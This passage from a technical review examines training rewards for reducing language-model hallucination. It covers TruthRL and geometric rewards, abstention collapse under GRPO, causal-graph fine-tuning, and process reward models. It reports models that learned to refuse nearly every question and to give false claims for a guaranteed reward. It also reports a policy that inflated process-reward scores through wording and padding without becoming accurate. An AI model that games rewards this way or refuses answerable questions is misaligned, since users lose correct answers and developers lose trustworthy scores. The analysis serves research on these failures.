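*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward with a penalty: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Gui and colleagues instead use what they call a geometric reward, which bases the amounts on the untrained model's results. If that model gets a share *x* of responses right and hallucinates in a share *y*, a right answer gets +*y* and a wrong one gets −*x*. The table uses the average rates they report for their two untrained models.

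| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Geometric, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.304 | 0 | −0.623 | 0.67 |
| Geometric, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.162 | 0 | −0.678 | 0.81 |

The geometric reward's break-even confidence is *x*/(*x* + *y*), which is the untrained model's success rate once its false refusals are left out. The reward therefore favors answering only when the answer is more likely to be right than the model's average response was before training. This threshold is low for weak models. A model that starts with 20 percent right and 60 percent hallucinated has a break-even confidence of 0.25, so the reward can favor an answer that is probably wrong. Gui and colleagues intend this because they want training to improve a weak model's accuracy first.

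GRPO compares responses within a group, so the effect of a reward also depends on what else the model wrote. Suppose it gets the Curie question without any passages and has to rely on memory. Of eight responses, one is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know." The advantages are:

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
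| TruthRL | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Geometric, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.81 | +0.97 | −0.75 |

The first reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. TruthRL's reward encourages abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group. Wei and colleagues say that abstaining is penalized in any group that also contains a right answer, but in this group it is encouraged. If five responses were right and one wrong, abstaining would be penalized, with an advantage of −0.71.

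None of these rewards checks the reasoning, so a right answer reached through Kraków would still get the largest advantage in the group.

### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know." Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four sets. The abstention percentage is calculated as 100 minus the other two.

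| Model | Documents | Untrained | Two-valued reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

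The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost no abstentions. It also raised the share of wrong answers by 9 to 10 percentage points when the model answered without documents. Because only the training differs, this is better evidence than most comparisons of finished models that outcome rewards can increase hallucination.

TruthRL's reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every row, but it also lost some right ones. With documents, the Llama model's rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower than under the two-valued reward, and its rate of right answers was 7.8 points lower. Only the Llama model with documents became more accurate than its untrained version. The Qwen model without documents lost 4.1 points of accuracy and abstained on more than two thirds of the questions.

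Much of the abstaining was appropriate. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the version trained with the two-valued reward answered nearly every one incorrectly. The model also rarely abstained on questions it could handle. On grade-school math, which it was not trained on, it abstained on 2.7 percent of problems and solved 84.6 percent, up from 83.0.

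Teaching abstention by imitation worked much worse on this test. R-Tuning, an earlier method, finds questions that a model can't answer and fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues treated a question as one the model couldn't answer if all 256 sampled responses were wrong. The resulting model abstained on 91.3 percent of the math problems and solved 2.4 percent.

The same list of questions didn't help as part of the reward either. When the researchers gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions, wrong answers on CRAG rose from 19.4 to 21.9 percent. They suspect the list goes out of date because they make it before training, and the model's abilities then change.

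They also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes the break-even confidence. The results are for the Llama model on CRAG with documents, and the right answers are calculated.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

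The behavior moved in the expected direction each time. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for saying "I don't know" because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. But that score is the average TruthRL reward, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage. If a wrong answer counted twice as much as a right one, the last row would lead by 18.9 points to 17.8. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the experiment can't determine.

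Adding a reward for good reasoning changed little. A judge model scored the untrained model's reasoning on CRAG at 50.2 percent and the TruthRL model's at 56.6. The simplest combined reward, which adds a reasoning score to the outcome reward, raised the reasoning score to 59.1 but lowered truthfulness from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other formulas for combining the rewards lowered both scores.

Even the first increase is weak evidence that the reasoning improved. The judge gave the untrained model's responses an average of 92 percent when the answer was right, 12.1 percent when it was wrong and 0 when the model abstained. If those averages had stayed the same, the change in the mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would alone have raised the overall score to about 54.4 percent.

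### Fewer wrong answers or more refusals?

Gui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal in their tests. Unanswerable questions make up half the weight in their averages, and a model earns the full reward for answering "I don't know" to them. Plain GRPO therefore already rewards some abstentions in these experiments.

Their method combines the geometric reward with the sentence weights described in the previous section. An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tests each part alone. The last column is calculated from the other two.

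| Training | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Wrongly refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Geometric reward alone | 79.8 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Sentence weights alone | 77.8 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Both | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

The geometric reward alone lowered hallucination by 5.6 points, and both parts together lowered it by 7.1. With both parts, the share of correct responses was about the same as under GRPO, so false refusals rose by nearly as much as hallucinations fell. These are percentages of all questions, but a model can wrongly refuse only answerable questions. Among those, false refusals rose from about 6 to 21 percent, and on MuSiQue, the hardest set, from about 11 to 37 percent.

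The totals look better with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Correct responses rose as hallucination fell, and false refusals rose only from 3.2 to 5.9 percent of all questions. The next table splits the results by question type. All figures are averages over the three test sets.

| Model | Training | Answerable: right (%) | Answerable: wrong (%) | Answerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
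| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 78.2 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Full method | 70.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 94.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 80.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Full method | 77.0 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 91.7 |

Both models answered fewer answerable questions correctly than they did after GRPO. The Llama model's overall gain came entirely from unanswerable questions, mostly those in HotpotQA, where it refused 87.0 percent, up from 64.1. This is an improvement for anyone who needs a model to notice missing evidence, but it doesn't show that the model became better at finding answers.

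When Gui and colleagues used the sentence weights alone, the Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 16.2 to 8.4 percent on answerable questions but rose from 12.5 to 15.7 percent on unanswerable ones. The weights discouraged poorly supported answers when the evidence was there, but getting the model to refuse when the evidence was missing required the outcome reward.

The size of the penalty seems to matter less than having one. Gui and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with TruthRL's reward, and 82.2 percent of its responses were correct and 9.3 percent hallucinated. Their own reward, without sentence weights, has a much higher break-even confidence (0.81 instead of 0.50), but its hallucination rate was only half a point lower than with TruthRL's reward, and its correct rate was 2.4 points lower. The comparison is imperfect because they ran TruthRL with PPO instead of GRPO. The ablation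 also doesn't include TruthRL's reward with sentence weights, a combination that might do as well as the full method.

### When a model stops answering altogether

Training a model on one question also changes what it does on others. Break-even confidence ignores this effect because it treats each question separately, as if the model could look up its chance of success and then decide. Bottman and Oblomkov's November 2026 experiments, mentioned earlier for gaps in the verifier, show what can happen as a result.

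In their abstention task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved grade-school math problems for a reward of 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ if wrong. Adding λ to all three amounts doesn't change GRPO's advantages, since the group average rises by λ too. Abstaining then earns a certain *b* = λ, a right answer earns *r* = 1 + λ, and a wrong one earns nothing. If *p* is the model's success rate when it answers, the quantity to watch is the same *pr*/*b* as before:

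$$\frac{p\,r}{b} = \frac{p\,(1+\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

This is above 1 when λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*). The model started with *p* = 0.701, so the threshold penalty was 2.34.

At a quarter of that penalty, the trained models abstained on 1 and 3 percent of new problems. At four times the threshold, the models from two runs both abstained on at least 99 percent of problems. They even refused every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. An ideal test taker would have answered those, because at this penalty answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above 0.90. Training had taught the models to refuse in general rather than to judge each problem.

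In contrast, a run at 1.25 times the threshold ended with the model answering 94 percent of the problems. Abstaining earned more reward at first because the ratio was 0.94, but the model's success rate rose past the necessary 0.75 within 40 steps.

By these numbers, some published rewards seem to start close to the threshold. If every question had an answer, the geometric reward would start at a ratio of exactly 1 for any model, because its penalty for a wrong answer is *x*/*y* times its reward for a right one and the starting success rate is *x*/(*x* + *y*). The threshold for TruthRL's reward is a success rate of 50 percent, and the untrained Llama model was right on about 53 percent of the CRAG questions it answered with documents, for a ratio of 1.06. These estimates are rough because Bottman and Oblomkov leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which moves the threshold.

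One of Wei and colleagues' failed runs fits this account. When they replaced the judge model with a rule-based check of the answer, the trained model answered 3.6 percent of CRAG questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and it abstained on the rest. A strict check rejects right answers that are worded unexpectedly, which lowers the success rate measured during training and could easily push the ratio below 1.

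### Why a real check can rescue honest answers

In the other two tasks, the guaranteed reward goes to a false claim instead. In the code task, the model receives it for answering "correct" on a buggy program. The other task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a goal follows from them. For example, given *p1* and *p2*, a rule that *p1* and *p2* imply *p3*, and a rule that *p3* implies *p4*, the goal *p4* is derivable. If the last rule required *p6* instead of *p3*, *p4* would not be derivable.

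A model can support "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that follows. Bottman and Oblomkov give a reward of *b* for "derivable" without a valid proof, and *r* for "underivable" with a valid list. On an underivable puzzle, *p* is the share of the model's lists that are valid.

The table shows the highest ratio, below the threshold, at which every run collapsed and the lowest ratio at which every run survived. A run survived if the model gave the honest kind of answer at least 60 percent of the time at the end. For abstention, the honest kind of answer is an actual answer instead of a claim of ignorance.

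| Task | Starting *p* | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, grade-school math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

When the honest answer survived at a ratio below 1, it did so because the model improved during training. In the two-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, the false claim always earned 0.6, while a valid list earned 0.737. At first only 77 percent of lists were valid, so the honest answer earned 0.57 on average and training favored the false claim. But the check rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at writing them. The honest answer earns more on average once 81 percent of lists are valid, and by step 160 the runs had reached 86 to 87 percent.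 About 11 points of the improvement came from better lists and only about 1 point from giving up on the hardest puzzles.

Under the random rewards mentioned earlier, a better list received no extra reward, so the honest answer never caught up. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real check avoided collapse, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model must improve before it stops attempting honest answers. The model can lose this race on a harder task. With three-level proofs and a ratio of 0.92, the share of honest answers in three runs with a real check fell to between 4 and 15 percent by step 40 and recovered only to between 20 and 47 percent by step 160. In the runs with random rewards, it ended at or near zero.

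### Why overpaying fails, and a schedule that may help

A developer could try to avoid the race by paying much more for honest answers, but the extra reward spills over to other questions. Half the programs in the code task are in fact correct. Updates on those programs push the model toward "correct" on buggy ones too, and updates on buggy programs push it toward "buggy" everywhere. To a first approximation, a GRPO step makes honest answers on the buggy programs more likely only when

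$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from the correct programs. On code, the required *pr*/*b* starts at about 2.1. As the model becomes consistent on the correct programs, κ shrinks and the required value falls toward 1.

This explains why runs with a ratio just above 1 got worse before they got better. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder identified 26 percent of buggy programs at step 10, none at step 30 and 39 percent at step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the model identified 92 percent of buggy programs at step 10, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

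Too high a ratio does similar damage. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still called 79 and 78 percent of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, those shares fell to 13 and 30 percent within 40 steps, and both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements before training that the damage would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. For these models, almost no ratio raises honest answers from the start without also producing false alarms.

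They propose starting with a high reward and cutting it later. The high ratio keeps the model attempting honest answers while the check improves them. The developer can switch to the lower reward once the current success rate makes *pr*/*b* greater than 1 at that level.

They tested this on Datalog. With two-level proofs, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then 100 steps at 0.95 answered honestly 89 to 99 percent of the time after the ratio was lowered. Both ratios use the original success rate. With the improved success rate, the second ratio was 1.06. Models trained at 0.95 from the start dropped as low as 6 to 48 percent before recovering to 68 to 85 percent.

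The benefit was larger with three-level proofs. The higher-reward phase rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and raised the success rate from 66 to 77 percent. Three runs at the lower reward then stayed at or above 67 percent and ended at 78 to 82 percent. Training at the lower reward throughout reached 20 to 47 percent.

The scheduled models trained for 40 more steps in total in the first test and 200 more in the second, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training. The first test was also a single run, and the three runs in the second all started from the same model. For abstention, the equivalent schedule would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this schedule, and none of their models had more than 3.8 billion parameters.

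### How often commercial models guess

Wei and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, on their four sets of questions. The table gives averages over the four sets. Every column except the one for wrong answers is calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong, as a share of all not right (%) |
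|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7 | 32.7 | 0.6 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 28.3 | 6.6 | 81 |
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 50.7 | 28.6 | 20.7 | 58 |
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, TruthRL | 50.9 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 43 |

In the last column, a model that always guesses scores 100 percent, and one that always abstains when it lacks the answer scores 0. By this measure, o3 almost never abstained when it should have. TruthRL lowered the large Llama model's score from 58 to 43 percent without reducing its number of correct answers.

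The measure doesn't account for how many questions a model can answer correctly. When it lacked the right answer, o3 guessed far more often than the untrained Llama model, but it answered many more questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to only 4 percent more of the questions.

These scores can't show why GPT-5 abstained more often than o3. The cause might be a penalty like TruthRL's, different training data or something else.

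## Does teaching a model to draw a causal graph reduce hallucination?

Writing a causal graph helps models with some questions about cause and effect, but there is little evidence that it stops them from fabricating facts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI 2026) makes the strongest claim of a wider benefit. Its method, CDCR-SFT, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to write a causal graph, reason over it and then answer.

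Some hallucinations may come from treating correlation as cause, such as writing that umbrellas make the pavement wet. A model may be less likely to make this mistake if it first draws a causal graph with no arrow between umbrellas and wet pavement.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which models asserted causal links between events that had none. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) uses example reasoning to correct this error in small models. But many false steps don't involve causes, such as "Curie grew up in Kraków", and a causal graph could repeat these factual errors.

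Li, Shen and colleagues also cite research in which models with better causal reasoning hallucinated less. This is a correlation, which may arise because more capable models both reason better about causes and hallucinate less.

### A question whose answer depends on the graph

CDCR-SFT's training data come from CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and computes the answers. The questions cover what an observation predicts, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if something had been different (counterfactuals).

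In one question, a husband's decision to set an alarm clock affects whether his wife sets it, and both decisions affect whether it rings. The table shows the chance that it rings.

| | Wife doesn't set it (%) | Wife sets it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8 | 54 |
| Husband sets it | 41 | 86 |

The wife sets the alarm 74 percent of the time if her husband doesn't, and 24 percent of the time if he does. The question is whether he makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence on her. To find this direct effect, we keep the wife's behavior as it would be if he did nothing:

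$$0.26\,(0.41-0.08) + 0.74\,(0.86-0.54) \approx 0.32$$

The effect is positive, so the answer is yes. But a model could also get this right without the graph, by simply comparing how often the alarm rings when he sets it (52 percent) and when he doesn't (42 percent).

The graph matters if we change two of the numbers. Suppose the wife sets the alarm 90 percent of the time when her husband doesn't, and 10 percent when he does. The alarm now rings 45.5 percent of the time when he sets it and 49.4 percent when he doesn't. Would the alarm be more likely to ring if someone made him set it?

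- If the husband decides first and his wife responds, making him set it also makes her much less likely to. The chance of ringing falls from 49.4 to 45.5 percent, so the answer is no.
- If the wife decides first and he responds, making him set it doesn't change what she did. The chance rises by 33 points if she hasn't set it and by 32 if she has, so the answer is yes.

The probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the direction of the arrow between husband and wife differs. A model that reverses this arrow can do all the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong answer.

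### How CDCR-SFT trains a model

The training set, CausalDR, has 25,368 examples. Each contains a question, a causal graph described in words, reasoning over the graph and an answer. To make them, Li, Shen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 questions from CLADDER, along with the correct graphs and symbolic solutions, and had it write out the graph and explain the reasoning in prose. They kept the outputs whose final answers matched CLADDER's.

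This is a weak outcome check. R1 had up to 15 attempts at each yes-or-no question, so random guessing would almost always have produced a match. R1 did have the solution to work from, but the solution could also contain errors. For example, the symbolic solution to the alarm question includes the line 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.41) + 0.24 × (0.54 − 0.08) = 0.32, although the left side equals 0.44. R1 corrected the sum in its explanation, but the explanation would have passed the check without the correction.

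The process produced 6,357 examples. The researchers made the rest by shuffling the order of the nodes and edges in the graphs, leaving the reasoning and answers unchanged. They added 10,000 general instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities, then trained the model with the usual next-token loss. This loss does correct reversed arrows, as Li, Shen and colleagues emphasize, but it has no separate term for the graph, so it weights a token in a wrong arrow the same as any other token.

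The study compared CDCR-SFT with five ways of prompting an untrained model, and with a version trained only on the questions and answers. The table shows accuracy on CLADDER and HaluEval. Each cell lists the scores for the best prompting method, answers-only training and CDCR-SFT, in that order.

| Model | CLADDER (%) | HaluEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.9 / 87.3 / 95.3 | 51.7 / 45.0 / 54.9 |
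| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 / 74.9 / 92.4 | 48.3 / 43.7 / 48.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 52.3 / 69.6 / 72.5 | 47.0 / 42.1 / 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.6 / 67.6 / 92.8 | 46.9 / 49.1 / 51.7 |

### Does a high CLADDER score show causal reasoning?

The Llama model scored 95.33 percent, slightly above the 94.8 percent that Li, Shen and colleagues give for humans. The difference is about 10 of the 1,906 test questions, which is within sampling error. The two scores also may not be comparable, because the human figure comes from another paper and the researchers had removed 189 faulty questions from their own test set.

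CLADDER also may not require much causal reasoning. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, including the first two probabilities and whether words such as "increase" appeared. The classifier answered 87 percent of the questions correctly. For one type of question, the phrasing alone determines CLADDER's answer, which is always no for "does X affect Y" and always yes for "does X not affect Y."

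Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 16,000 CLADDER questions and answers, without graphs or reasoning, and all four scored above 94 percent. One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that reached 95.33 percent with CDCR-SFT. Li, Shen and colleagues kept the stories and graphs in their training and test sets separate, which may have made their test harder, but a pattern in the phrasing can still carry over to new stories.

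When Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the description of the graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models might have guessed the missing arrows from the variable names and probabilities, so this doesn't prove that they ignored causes. But GPT-5.5, which scored 94.7 percent on CLADDER with reasoning switched on, did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a similar set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions, where it scored 50.3 percent.

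Better graphs are also unlikely to explain most of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 18-point accuracy gain after CDCR-SFT training. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the graphs that each model drew before and after training, and this model's average rating rose only from 8.97 to 9.17 out of 10. Drawing the graph is mostly copying, because CLADDER questions typically state the arrows outright ("Husband has a direct effect on wife and alarm clock").

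### The 10 percent gain on HaluEval

The paper's abstract reports "10% improvements" on HaluEval, and its conclusion gives a reduction in hallucination of up to 11 percent. Compared with the best prompting method for each model, the gains were 3.2, 0.2, 3.4 and 4.9 percentage points, or about 6, 0.4, 7 and 10 percent in relative terms. Only the last gain, on Mistral, matches the 10 percent figure. The 11 percent figure appears to be the 11.5-point gap on the Llama model between CDCR-SFT and the worst prompting method. That method samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer.

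The final scores are also close to chance. In HaluEval's original design, Li, Cheng and colleagues show the model either a genuine or an invented text, chosen at random, and ask whether it contains a hallucination, so guessing would score 50 percent. With 1,500 test items, sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, so only the Llama model's 54.9 percent is clearly better than guessing. On the question-answering part, all four models scored below 50 percent after training. Moreover, the test measures whether a model recognizes hallucinations in text it is given, which may not affect how often it hallucinates in its own writing.

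The answers-only version tests whether extra training data could explain the gains. CDCR-SFT scored 2.6 to 10.0 points higher than this version on HaluEval, so the questions and answers alone don't account for its results. But the answers-only version leaves out both the graph and the reasoning, and a model trained to answer immediately may do worse than one trained to reason first, whatever form the reasoning takes. To isolate the graph's effect, the researchers would have needed to train a model on R1's prose explanations of the same questions.

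### Dependency graphs for checking claims

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine causal graphs with reinforcement learning. Their method, SCM-GRPO, trains a model to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim that depends on several facts. The model writes the graph as part of its output, whereas other researchers use counterfactuals and corrections for confounding to change the reward itself.

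The arrows in these graphs show which facts a conclusion depends on, not what causes what. Bu and colleagues state that the method does not perform interventions or counterfactual inference. For the claim that the Vistula flows through the city where Curie grew up, the graph would have two evidence nodes, one for Curie growing up in Warsaw and one for the Vistula flowing through Warsaw, with arrows to a single conclusion. The model may add a conclusion only after adding the nodes that the conclusion depends on.

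An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first learned this format from 10,440 examples written by a larger model. GRPO then used three rules to score its responses:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,\gamma\tanh\left(\frac{U-V}{\delta}\right) - 0.2\,\lambda\,d$$

In the best run, $R_{\text{correct}}$ was 20 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $U$ is the number of evidence nodes, $V$ is the number of conclusions, and $d$ is how far the response falls outside a target length of 80 to 160 tokens. The other symbols are constants. The middle term favors graphs with more evidence and fewer conclusions.

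None of these rules compares an evidence node with the documents. A graph that puts Curie's childhood in Kraków would have the same number of nodes and the same correct verdict, so it would earn the same reward at the same length. Adding two irrelevant nodes about Paris and the Seine would raise $U-V$ from 1 to 3 and earn more, as long as the response stayed within the target length. Bu and colleagues report "structural faithfulness" above 95 percent, but the Kraków graph would pass this check too, because it tests only that the graph has no loops and that each conclusion's listed sources appear before it.

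After training, 88.7 percent of the nodes were evidence nodes, or nearly eight for every conclusion. Most of the claims in these tests take two or three reasoning steps, and none takes more than four. The model may have learned to use more evidence, or to list more nodes because doing so increases the reward.

SCM-GRPO raised average verdict accuracy across five test sets to 71.0 percent, from 58.4 percent for the untrained model. The same model reached 64.3 percent with ProgramFC, a method that has it write a small program to check the claim. Asking for a graph without training lowered the average accuracy of all three models tested by 4 to 5 points.

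The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the graph, because Bu and colleagues didn't train the model on the same claims without one. In a separate comparison, supervised fine-tuning alone reached 73.3 percent accuracy, and adding GRPO raised this to 75.4 percent. In another, removing the reward for evidence nodes lowered accuracy from 75.4 to 74.3 percent. All the accuracies in that comparison are multiples of 1/171, which suggests that the test set had 171 claims and that the difference was two claims.

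### Why longer graphs may do worse

The length rule comes from the observation that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy rose and then fell as its graphs grew longer. Shorter graphs worked better for claims that required few steps, but very short ones hurt accuracy on claims that required more.

Bu and colleagues conclude that too much structure adds noise. But difficult claims may lead to both longer graphs and more mistakes, which could explain the decline even if longer graphs did no harm.

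The experiments with the target length are better evidence because they change the length directly. Accuracy was 75.4 percent with a target of 80 to 160 tokens, 69.0 percent with 120 to 240, and 69.6 percent with 160 to 320. Longer targets seem to reduce accuracy, at least on this small test. No run used a target below 80 tokens, so these experiments can't confirm that accuracy also falls when the reasoning is too short.

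### When the graph is wrong

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a graph from that of extra reasoning. The study used Corr2Cause, a test in which a model is told which variables are correlated and which are independent, then judges whether a causal claim must be true. Several graphs may fit the same facts, so the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them.

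Without any training, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a summary of the possible graphs in a fixed format and then used it to answer. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken "yes" answers, was 86.4 with this method. It scored 73.0 when it answered in one turn with detailed instructions, and 67.6 when it wrote a prose analysis first and answered in a second turn. An extra round of prose therefore did not produce the same improvement as the graph summary.

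To test whether the model relied on the graph, the researchers replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. With only the graph and the claim as input, the model switched to the opposite answer in 90 percent of cases. With the original facts included, it still switched in 28 percent, so a wrong graph can override correct evidence.

The model's own graphs rarely had this problem. In one full run, 98.4 percent of the well-formed graphs implied the right answer, and on a smaller set of questions, most errors occurred because the model failed to produce a usable graph.

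But Corr2Cause, unlike ordinary text, supplies every fact needed to build the graph. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model draw graphs from 12 difficult stories. Most of the arrows were right, but only 10 percent of the graphs matched the original exactly. Fine-tuning may not solve this. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), a fine-tuned model was right only 35.1 percent of the time on the most complex graphs, where guessing would score 50 percent.

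### Tasks with no causal content

A graph can also be unsuited to the task. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about family relationships. The models scored 17.8 and 22.2 percent with graphs, and 70.6 and 55.0 percent with prose. Even when the researchers supplied correct graphs, accuracy reached only 34 percent.

The most direct test of whether causal training reduces other hallucinations used models that answer questions about images. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) fine-tuned five of these models on 45,000 examples, most of which included a short causal chain such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple." The models' average hallucination rate when describing images barely changed, from 54 to 53 percent.

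Some models didn't learn to write better causal chains from the training, so they had no new skill to apply. Among the two that clearly improved, the hallucination rate fell from 48 to 43 percent in one and rose from 41 to 43 percent in the other.

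## Can causal reasoning improve the reward itself?

Causal reasoning can raise accuracy, usually by a few percentage points, but the studies of the main methods didn't measure hallucination. Researchers have used causal graphs to work out why a step score might mislead, then corrected the score or designed a new one. Most of these corrections depend on hard-to-check assumptions about hidden variables.

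A step score may depend on features that accompany good reasoning, such as length or confident phrasing, instead of on what makes the reasoning right. In the umbrella example, paying people for every open umbrella would produce more open umbrellas but no more rain. Similarly, training a model on a flawed step score can make its steps longer or more confident without making its reasoning more accurate.

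### What else a step score responds to

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to math problems, which were edited in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. Adding steps that restated earlier ones raised a Qwen model's score by more than a tenth for 47.6 percent of solutions. Reordering steps raised the Math-Shepherd model's score by that much for 32.8 percent. Phrases such as "clearly" had less effect, raising scores by that much for at most 13.9 percent of solutions.

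Restatements can raise a score through simple arithmetic. If a response's score is the average of its step scores, adding $m$ steps to the original $k$ changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{added}} - \bar r_{\text{original}})$$

If the two steps of the Kraków response score 0 and 1, their average is 0.5. Adding two more copies of the true second step raises the average to 0.75, although the first step is still false.

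The evidence on length is mixed. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that steps got higher scores after a language model lengthened them without changing their meaning. But *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two process reward models and found that rewording, lengthening or shortening steps changed the average score by at most 0.04.

Training can still exploit a reward's sensitivity to wording that simple edits don't reveal. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy using only the scores of a process reward model. The trained policy's average score on new competition problems was 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the original, but its accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4 percent. Rewording the new responses without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.472, so 43 percent of the gain came from wording. The other 57 percent remained,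 which suggests that correcting for style alone would not have repaired the reward.

An edit is a clean intervention only if it changes nothing except the intended feature. Human annotators checked 500 of Shihab and colleagues' edited solutions and found the reasoning still valid in 98.9 percent of those with added confidence phrases, 96.4 percent of those with restatements and 88.7 percent of those with reordered steps. The researchers removed the invalid edits they found, but similar ones probably remain among the unchecked solutions. Automatic rewriting may also change more than intended, for example by clarifying a step as well as lengthening it.

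### Averaging over a confounder

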